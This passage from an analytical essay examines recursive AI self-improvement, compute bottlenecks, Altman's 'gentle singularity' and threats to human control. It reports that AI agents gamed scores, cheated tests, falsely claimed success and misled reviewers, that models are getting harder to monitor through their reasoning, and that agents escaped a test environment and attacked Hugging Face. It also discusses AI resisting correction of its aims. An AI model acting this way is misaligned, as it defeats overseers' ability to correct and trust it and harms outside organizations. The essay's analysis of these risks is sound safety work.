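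Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He stresses that the 49% is not a probability, because the input ranges only represent the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws. Learning how fast efficiency really grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. The laboratories could do a lot to settle this question by publishing figures they presumably already have.

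### Whether scarce compute stops the acceleration

Tadepalli leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which is the most disputed part of the subject. Millions of AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. How much the shortage would slow research depends on how far thought can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn as much from smaller ones, or ideas might always need a large and expensive test.

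Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used changes in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, as the prices of the two changed, to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other. If the elasticity is above 1, extra research labour can make up for a fixed stock of compute. If it is below 1, extra labour can't, and an explosion would happen only if each discovery made the next one easier. But if discoveries had that effect, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

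Whitfill and Wu got both answers, depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories had bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But frontier models had also grown, so an experiment near the size of the latest model had become more expensive. When they counted such experiments instead, the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

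The data are too thin to decide between the two, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute stayed at a third of its training compute. Their results would hold for any constant ratio, but if the ratio changed much over time, the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests how little outsiders know about this ratio.

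Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments take a lot of computing power and that training a new model takes months, but they think both obstacles can be worked around. In their summary of the paper, they point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. An AI workforce could therefore keep running more experiments on the same chips.

This reply is right if researchers can keep running experiments of the same size. But Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms improve the frontier model by the same proportion. If experiments have to stay close to the frontier to be informative, they grow with it, and the number that fits on the chips stays the same. The reply then also depends on AI getting better at predicting from small experiments what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate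 from very small scales, and they think more research could plausibly improve these methods. They call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair.

A related difficulty would remain even if experiments required no resources. Some of the best algorithms help mainly with very large training runs. In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which a better algorithm raises capability only when there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, if the stock of chips stopped growing, capability would stop rising even if AI kept inventing better algorithms, so software progress alone could not sustain an explosion.

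### Altman's three loops

Besides the research loop, Altman's essay relies on two others, one running through spending on data centres and one through robots. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), also describes three loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production respectively. In a software explosion, better software is enough to keep progress accelerating. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip production as well.

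The two lists only partly match. Altman's research loop mainly involves software, but he also hopes AI will discover "new computing substrates", which would be a step towards the AI-technology type. His robots belong to the full-stack type. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls what they might produce an "industrial explosion", in which industry grows at a rapidly increasing rate.

Forethought has no exact counterpart to the data-centre loop, because a company can buy more chips without AI having improved them. Cunningham and colleagues do model such a loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and data, which make AI more capable. But they note that the laboratories get most of their money from outside investors rather than revenue. Altman writes that economic value has started this flywheel, but so far investors largely fund it, based on what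 they expect AI to earn.

Even if the software research loop is too weak to cause an explosion alone, it could still cause one in combination with the economic loops. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops sum to more than 1. If the research loop really had a strength of 0.6, the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.4.

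The other loops are slower, though. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first and chip production, which has the longest delays, last. Davidson and colleagues think an explosion involving hardware might start more gradually but could still become very fast. They suggest that each loop could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, a very speculative figure. The delays in building factories support Altman's expectation of a gradual start, but they are little help in predicting how fast progress would be once the factories were built.

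### One smooth curve

Altman's image of a curve that is vertical ahead and flat behind fits an exponential, which looks the same from every point on it. If efficiency doubles every four months, it grows eightfold every year, so people who coped with last year's growth have some reason to think they can cope with next year's, although the absolute change would be larger each time.

An accelerating curve is also smooth. In the example with an r of 1.2, efficiency rises without a jump or a kink until it diverges, and the curve too looks steep ahead and flat behind. The difference is that its doubling time keeps shrinking. Someone living through such growth could find every month much like the one before and still be wrong to expect the next year to resemble the last.

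The difference is also hard to see early on. With a first doubling of four months and λ at 0.6, efficiency would grow in one year by a factor of 6.7 if r were 0.8, by 8 if r were 1, and by 9.4 if r were 1.2. Current estimates of annual efficiency growth differ by more than these three figures do. After three years, the gains would be factors of about 100, 500 and 10,000. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes the more general point that a research system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. It adds that progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, so a fast year would not prove that an explosion had begun.

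AI progress is not quite smooth, because it comes in generations of models. If the time between generations has a lower limit, as Ord expects, an accelerating loop must produce larger and larger steps from one generation to the next. A curve drawn through those steps would look smooth on a chart even if each new model surprised people more than the last.

Altman also writes that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating". He may only mean that the absolute gains get bigger, as they do on any exponential. But if he means that the doubling time will keep shrinking, progress is faster than exponential, and the reassurance he draws from the past no longer follows.

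As evidence, he asks readers to think back to 2020 and compare how the next five years would have sounded then with how they felt. Those years did pass without a visible break. But people still did nearly all of the AI research, and the loop he describes had hardly begun, so those years are poor evidence of how the loop will feel when it is strong.

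## What the loop does to human control

A stronger research loop could weaken human control even if no system rebels, because people would have more work to check and less time to check it. Researchers also worry about faults that one generation of AI passes to the next, systems that protect their own aims, and rivalry between companies. Some of these problems would arise only near full RSI, but several already apply to delegated research.

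### Less time for each generation

Developers cannot always speed up testing by buying more chips. Suppose testers need six weeks to examine a new model. If a new model arrives every six months, testing takes up about a quarter of the interval. If the loop shortens the interval to six weeks, the next model is ready just as the testers finish, so their findings apply to a system that developers are about to replace.

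*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for a similar reason. The agents in the paper could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training on one chip and an automatic test. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many such runs to observe them reliably.

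Assisted research already causes a mild version of this problem, since any speed-up shortens the interval. It becomes severe in delegated research, where AI might finish its part of a round in days.

However, developers decide when a finished model may start work on its successor, so the loop can get ahead of the tests only if developers stop waiting for the results. In a September post that Fortune (2026) quotes, OpenAI said that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing limit on AI progress, in which case slow testing would hold back the loop. People can therefore keep control despite the lost time, but waiting means giving up more progress as the loop gets stronger. In the example, the same six-week wait first sets development back by a quarter of a generation and later by a whole one.

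### More work than people can check

If engineers merge eight times as much code as before, as Anthropic reports, someone who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would now need eight hours. To ease this bottleneck, Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer helps, but it would still have missed the other two-thirds. The bugs were also accidental, and code that a misaligned system had written to look harmless would be harder to catch.

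Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it mid-task less and less often. It treats this as evidence that the code works, and Claude's rising success rates support that. But interventions would also become rarer if people had stopped looking closely. One employee told colleagues that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

This argument mainly concerns delegated research. People could remain the judges on paper while approving work they no longer understand.

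The reply is that people don't have to read everything, because checking work is often much easier than producing it. An engineer can time a program and confirm that it gives the right answers without following every line. People can also inspect a random sample of the work.

This works best if the remaining errors are random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that they will not be. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive are the ones people are least likely to notice. AI also makes mistakes that a person rarely would. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers also face more pressure to hurry as AI produces more work.

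Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Developers could count these cases only because they had caught them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they worry about tasks where nobody has an answer to check against.

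### Faults that pass to successors

AI already helps shape how later models behave. Pachocki explains that during training an AI system usually judges whether a model's actions fit a written description of good behaviour. If the judge overlooks some kind of misconduct, the new model can learn that the misconduct goes unpunished, and that model may later judge its own successor. Anthropic's Jack Clark, as reported by The Decoder, says that in some training environments cheating is the most efficient solution, so the model learns that cheating is good.

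If each generation keeps 98% of the conduct its developers intended, 82% of the original remains after 10 generations and 49% after 35. In Clark's own, milder calculation, a method that is 99.9% accurate drops to about 95% accuracy after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If each generation repeats the same fault instead of adding a new one, fidelity falls more slowly than calculated. It falls faster if one fault makes others more likely, for example when a model that tolerates cheating grades the next one.

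Repair makes an even bigger difference. The following figures are illustrations, with each generation introducing faults that would cost 2% of the remaining fidelity:

| What testers repair | After 10 generations | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| A fifth of all accumulated faults, every generation | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Half of each generation's new faults, but never the rest | 90% | 70% | 37% |

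Even modest repair stops the decline if testers can eventually find every kind of fault, but it only slows the decline if some faults stay hidden. The argument from inheritance therefore depends mostly on which faults the testers miss.

A single percentage also gives all faults equal weight. A model might become 2% less polite without much harm, while a small loss of honesty towards its testers could hide all its other faults.

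The danger begins in delegated research, once AI writes much of the training data and does much of the grading, but it takes many generations to build up. At two generations a year, 35 generations would take more than 17 years, which leaves time for repair. Full RSI could produce them much faster and would remove the people who might notice the decline.

### Systems that keep their aims

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any aim would try to keep it, because it would judge a proposed change by the aims it has now. He imagines an agent that loves books and faces an alteration that would make it enjoy burning them. It would resist the alteration because it now values the books its future self would destroy. By the same reasoning, a system would try to protect its aims through every later generation if developers got them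 exactly right, but it would also have a reason to resist correction if they got them slightly wrong.

This argument depends on something close to full RSI, in which AI chooses its successor's values. In weaker forms, people still set the training goals, although an agent that did most of the work could influence the result without telling them.

Today's models do not fit Omohundro's picture well, because developers retrain them routinely and their aims seem easy to change. That can be a problem too, because Pachocki writes that a model with generally well-aligned thoughts can learn to twist them if its developers then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. Omohundro's argument applies to more coherent systems, and nobody has shown that current methods will produce them.

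Even a system that tried to preserve its aims might not know how. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares credit Vernor Vinge with the idea that nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent agent will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. A system building a more intelligent successor must therefore rely on general reasons to trust it.

Researchers have studied idealized agents that act only after proving that the action is safe. Such an agent should be able to approve any successor that follows the same rule. To do so, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both use the same logic, the agent cannot prove this. By Löb's theorem, a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that all its own proofs are sound. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation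 can prove less than the last.

Fallenstein and Soares think real AI is unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. Laboratories certainly don't; they test a new model and accept it if the results look good enough. Testing avoids the logical obstacle but doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a more capable model will meet situations its testers did not foresee.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI system would have the same reason to fear creating a smarter successor as people have to fear creating smarter AI, which is that the new system might not share its creator's aims. In a forum comment, posting as petersalib, he adds that editing its own code would not make the system any safer, because the new version might have different goals and would then want to keep them. He allows that a system might be able to predict such a change and stop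 just before it, but he isn't sure.

If Salib is right, AI might slow the loop by itself. But a system might work out how to preserve its own aims without working out how to preserve people's. Current agents also generally do the research that developers give them, even when it helps to replace them. And a refusal would not restore human control. People could at least discuss a system's reasons if it openly declined to build its successor, but if it secretly did the work badly, they would have lost control of their own research.

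### Rivals who do not wait

Competition can weaken control even if every AI system does exactly what its developer intends. This already happens in assisted research, because a company can gain an advantage as soon as AI makes its research faster. The temptation to cut human checks is stronger in delegated research, where they would take up most of each round. Anthropic writes that if laboratories agreed to pause, the incentive to quietly break the agreement would be "enormous", because whoever continued could take the lead.

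Competition also influences which abilities developers give their models. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but the company considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Commenting on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz writes that he would prefer AI to be worse at self-improvement and better at mathematics or, better still, medicine. He blames competitive pressure for the opposite emphasis. OpenAI's choice also shows that companies have some control over the direction of progress.

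Pachocki responds to the problem of competition by saying that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling when necessary. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. A company may also lose customers if its agents cause damage, so caution isn't always a commercial disadvantage. But the benefits of moving first go mainly to the company, while others bear much of the risk. Voluntary restraint therefore seems weak unless rivals can verify that everyone is practicing it.

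### When AI does the safety research

Agents that speed up research on making AI more capable can also speed up research on making it safe. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it is crucial to use frontier AI to develop safety methods, estimate risks and hold back capabilities when necessary. A stronger loop could then bring better tests and better evidence for deciding when to stop, as well as more capable models.

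Another essay in the series, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, addresses the most difficult part of this plan. If AI advances quickly, human researchers may be too few and too slow to solve alignment in time. Carlsmith's intermediate goal is AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He summarizes the prospects as "we have a real shot; there are a lot of ways we can fail".

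#### The April experiment

The first detailed evidence is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). The experiment imitates the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than people. A weak model teaches a stronger one using imperfect training examples. Researchers then measure how much of the performance gap they have recovered, from 0% if the stronger model ends up no better than its teacher to 100% if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

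Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five more days they had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison is less even than it looks. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week. They could also submit their answers for scoring as often as they liked. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede that this encouraged the agents to game the score.

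The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method did well in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it recovered 78% in the original experiment, so Anthropic may never have tried the best method, which recovered 97%, at full scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the weak result came from a fault in how they applied the idea, not from a fundamental limit.

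Some agents also cheated in small ways. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They now expect the main difficulty to move from producing ideas to designing tests that agents can improve on without exploiting them.

#### The August experiment

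Chen and colleagues gave a similar system a broader set of problems in August. Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten known failures in small open models. These included deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method and sent the resulting model to a separate evaluator. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

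The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The share was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For every failure, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the original ones.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. But the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Still, the result shows that agents can search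 through many plausible ideas cheaply.

An agent team did no better when it started from a human idea. In this delegated safety research, people chose the failures and the tests, but within those limits the agents seem to have needed little guidance.

The last part of the experiment comes closest to a research loop. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. That is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was aligning, at 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the same kind of audit score that the researchers used for the comparison. They did not check whether the improvement would survive the extensive further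 training on other tasks that a model would undergo in a real loop.

Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which omits "reliably". The term "well-characterized" describes the main limit of the result. Agents can improve a measurable kind of conduct, but the most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has learned to measure.

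### Why safety results are harder to check

Developers can usually test the results of capabilities research directly. They train a model, measure its score, change the training and try again. Safety researchers want to know what a powerful model would do in situations where misconduct could be disastrous, but they can't create those situations to find out. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from it about the real case.

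Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear standard of success and that human opinion about the answer is systematically unreliable. Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose the error. In alignment, developers might discover the error only after they had deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues stress that this could happen even if no research agent was trying to deceive anyone.

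Combining correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault in the next model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. Now suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that would make every study miss the fault. The chance of missing it is then at least 5%, however many studies the agents produce. Automated research makes this mistake more likely because copies of one model share their training and many of their blind spots.

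Carlsmith's answer is to start with empirical safety research, which uses experiments and is easier to evaluate than conceptual work. Success there might provide better tools for the harder questions. The plan is reasonable, and both Anthropic experiments fit it. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that even straightforward experiments require judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what an agent did. They propose testing automated research on completed projects whose results are too recent for the agents to have learned, so that people can check the agents' conclusions against the known results.

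The speed of safety research matters only relative to the speed of capability research. Suppose that developing a new generation of AI and doing the safety work for it each take 12 months now. If the loop makes capability research four times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, a new generation will arrive every three months but still require six months of safety work, so safety research will fall behind despite having sped up.

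In the same commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz adds that automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement seem to require very similar abilities. An agent good enough to do alignment research could therefore probably speed up capability research too. Pachocki sees a benefit in this overlap, because advances in alignment have usually come with general progress in AI. He may be right about the past, but the overlap makes it hard for safety research to get ahead. Developers would have to give safety research a larger share of their agents and chips, or delay their capability research.

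### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's independent investigation, published in August, covered about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

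Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group thought the incident fell short of a singularity. Jackson said the agents had pursued a human-assigned task in a way the researchers did not expect, rather than setting their own goals, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

Jackson is right that people kept the power to stop the agents, but human control also includes understanding and restricting them. The restrictions failed, and OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The power to stop the agents was of little use until OpenAI knew that it was needed.

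Their training had some effect. Pachocki notes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people, even as they ignored other limits they should have inferred from their training.

Anthropic had similar trouble. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, by the company's own account, Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The incidents at both companies show that developers can lose track of agents with a narrow task. They are not evidence of full RSI, or of a loop that its developers could no longer keep up with, because neither company's agents were building a successor. Delegated research would give many more agents access to the code and training of the next model.

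#### Reasoning that is harder to read

OpenAI detects misconduct mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, because a model that learned which thoughts to avoid writing down might still act on them. Pachocki, discussing GPT-6 Astra and related models, reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this method. The models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

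Pachocki also says that Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can behave better and still be harder to monitor, but weaker monitoring gives both OpenAI and outsiders less reason to be confident in the alignment claim. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to restore some of the lost ability to monitor models, for example by training monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

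Automated safety research depends on the same tool. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues used another AI system to search the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating, and it found 39 cases. Most were repeated submissions of an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this system caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but adds that later models may not. A future study could therefore find less cheating only because its agents revealed less of it in their reasoning.

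The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". The incidents are consistent with this, since an agent can break into a real organization and still be far from able to cause a catastrophe. METR had also agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and the rating applies to one model with particular safeguards. If the next model does more of the research and shows less of its reasoning, Anthropic will have to justify the rating again with weaker evidence.

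## In which senses a self-accelerating transition could be gentle

Life went on as usual for most people while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The episode was gentle in how it felt, but not by the standard of whether a developer could notice its own mistakes in time.

"Gentle" can mean at least three things. A transition is gradual if AI's capability rises without a sudden jump. It is bearable if people and institutions can adjust as changes come, and correctable if they can notice serious mistakes and undo them in time. None of these guarantees the others. Smoking harms the lungs gradually and smokers can bear it for decades, but they may be unable to undo the damage by the time they notice it. A power cut is sudden, yet engineers can usually correct it within hours.

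### What Altman asserts, expects and hopes

Altman is most definite that the change will be gradual. He writes, with no "if" or "probably", that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He expects the new social contract to arrive gradually too.

Altman says without qualification that people will go on being "capable of adapting to almost anything", but only that living through the singularity will "probably" feel manageable. The second claim is about feelings, and people can feel that they are managing while their courts, schools and tax systems fall behind.

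He expects mistakes to be correctable because people will learn from them quickly, but only "if we can harness the collective will and wisdom of people". This expectation belongs to the second step of his proposed path, so it also assumes that developers have already solved alignment, which is the first step.

The essay closes with the hope of a smooth and uneventful passage, but its author expects some serious mistakes.

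Altman is thus surest that the transition will be gradual, which is the least reassuring of the three.

### How fast a "slow" takeoff can be

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a widely used definition of slow takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". In the version quoted by the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

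Suppose world output doubled between the start of 2028 and the end of 2031, growing by about 19% a year, then doubled again in 2032. This would be slow by Christiano's definition, although the economy would have quadrupled in five years. At 3% growth a year, quadrupling takes about 47 years. Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and called those lasting months or years "moderate". CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, likewise warns in its textbook that Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only compared with the fast kind.

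The definition is still useful because a four-year doubling would give people some warning before a one-year doubling, though the warning might be short. Tom Davidson once estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep.

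Gradual progress in AI can also reach the rest of the world suddenly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. As long as the AI part is small, even rapid growth there barely changes the total. Suppose it starts at 1% of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest stays the same size. The whole economy then grows by an ordinary 3% in the first year, followed by 12%, 42% and 118% in the next three. Although the AI part grows at a constant rate, this takeoff fails Christiano's test for slowness, because total output doubles within a single year before any four-year doubling is complete.

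Gradual progress matters mainly because it can help people correct mistakes. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Today developers can discover a jailbreak and fix it in the next version. In a fast takeoff they might have to find every such weakness before release, because the system could soon become too powerful to modify safely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reports that OpenAI's strategy relies on this connection and assumes a slow, continuous takeoff is safest.

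Small steps help only if there is enough time between them. A hundred small improvements in a month leave testers no better off than a single large one. CeSIA therefore treats a takeoff's speed and its continuity as separate questions. When Altman writes that the singularity happens bit by bit, he addresses only continuity.

### Whether people can adapt to almost anything

As evidence that people adapt, Altman points to how quickly they stop being amazed. Someone who marvels at a beautiful paragraph written by AI soon wonders when AI will write a whole novel. He also says that, after some initial shock, most of us are used to living with AI.

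In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the most detailed published reply to Altman's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people are used to AI at all. He thinks they mostly ignore what it can do, because they are busy and take only the easiest benefits. He admits that he had not found time to learn everything the latest models could do for him. If he is right, life looks ordinary because people have barely started to use AI, and Altman is mistaking slow uptake for successful adaptation.

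Altman also reassures readers that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people already did all of this in 1000 BCE, so their still doing it would be very weak evidence that the world had not changed much.

His main objection is that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, takes the resources they need or competes with them while being far more capable. Altman wrote that people can adapt to "almost" anything, so the two men disagree about whether superintelligence is one of the exceptions.

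#### Getting used to change and keeping up with it

*The future will be weirder than that* imagines a world full of superhuman AI systems that think a hundred times as fast as people. To convey how this might feel, it describes a person who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences only five years. In February of the first year, Henry VIII breaks with Rome. In May, Mary burns Protestants, and by the end of the month Elizabeth has reversed everything. Yet life in December feels the same as it did in January.

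This person might well get used to the news, but a three-year weaving apprenticeship they began in 1520 would end in 1820, when power looms were replacing hand weavers. People can adjust their expectations within weeks, while learning a trade or bringing up a child takes years, however fast the rest of the world moves. Altman's examples are all about expectations, so they don't show that people could keep up where adapting takes years.

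The comparison probably exaggerates the speed of change. AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people won't necessarily change the world a hundred times as fast, because it would still have to wait for crops to grow and factories to be built.

People at AI companies already live with something like this. In Anthropic's June report, one employee says colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, which created "a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster, but each request to it is one a colleague no longer gets. Another employee says that on days when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". These are only two people, and Anthropic chose their remarks, so they may not be representative. Both were still doing their jobs, so the change was bearable in that sense, though neither describes it as easy.

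### Whether the industrial revolution is a guide

Altman cites how jobs changed after the industrial revolution as a reason to expect that people will find new things to do. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs are fake and that we are playing games to entertain ourselves. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt they will feel important to the people doing them.

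Amodei makes a similar but more careful argument in his 2024 essay. He notes that civilization has already moved from hunting to farming, from farming to feudalism and from feudalism to industry. He argues that as long as AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% makes people more productive and can grow until it again employs almost everyone. But in the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and so widely effective that this no longer works, and the economy will need a new form, which he thinks nobody has yet worked out.

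His 10% shows where the historical comparison may fail. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that earlier machines either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks, which left people free to do more complex work. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. AI could increasingly do both, and might also be better at the new jobs people would otherwise have moved into.

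Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for humans. Wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, but they collapse before automation is complete. Several good years for workers would therefore be consistent with both Altman's forecast and a much worse one.

Altman also has an answer that does not rely on the industrial revolution. He writes that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care very much about machines, so demand could last for work that has value because a person does it. Mowshowitz accepts this exception, and his own example of chess supports it, because people still want to watch two humans play even though computers are much better. But many people evidently do care about machines, or can learn to. Kulveit and colleagues observe that some people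 already have AI romantic partners and that a growing number describe chatbots as close friends.

Chess is a less encouraging precedent for what Altman calls "the merge", in which people join with AI and benefit from its abilities. Mowshowitz recalls that teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone for only a brief period, after which the humans contributed nothing.

The comparison with the industrial revolution also conflicts with Altman's hopes for faster research, because the faster change comes, the less we can learn from industrialization about how people will cope. Industrialization took several generations, so much of the adjustment happened when children chose different work from their parents. If eighty years of such change came ten times as fast, it would take eight years, and most workers would have to change occupations themselves.

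### Whether the physical world slows everything down

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that the transition will be slower because he expects additional intelligence to bring little benefit wherever something else is in short supply. For example, hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force much if it has run out of planes. He calls the benefit of additional intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence", adapting the economists' question of how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring when everything else stays the same. His argument does not depend on people's ability to adapt.

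He lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far more intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
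- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and are often reluctant to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

This is a convincing case against a transformation within days, but a much weaker case for slow change, and Amodei does not use it as one. He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, such as by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals or by helping to improve the clinical trial system. He thinks a few great discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that enough additional talent could make them ten or more times as frequent. The gene-editing method CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but another 25 years passed before anyone realized what it could do, and the limiting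 factor seems to have been intelligence.

The limits people impose also depend on alignment. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to go faster. A misaligned AI might be willing to do either, so laws would slow it down only if somebody could enforce them.

#### Bottlenecks that people feel

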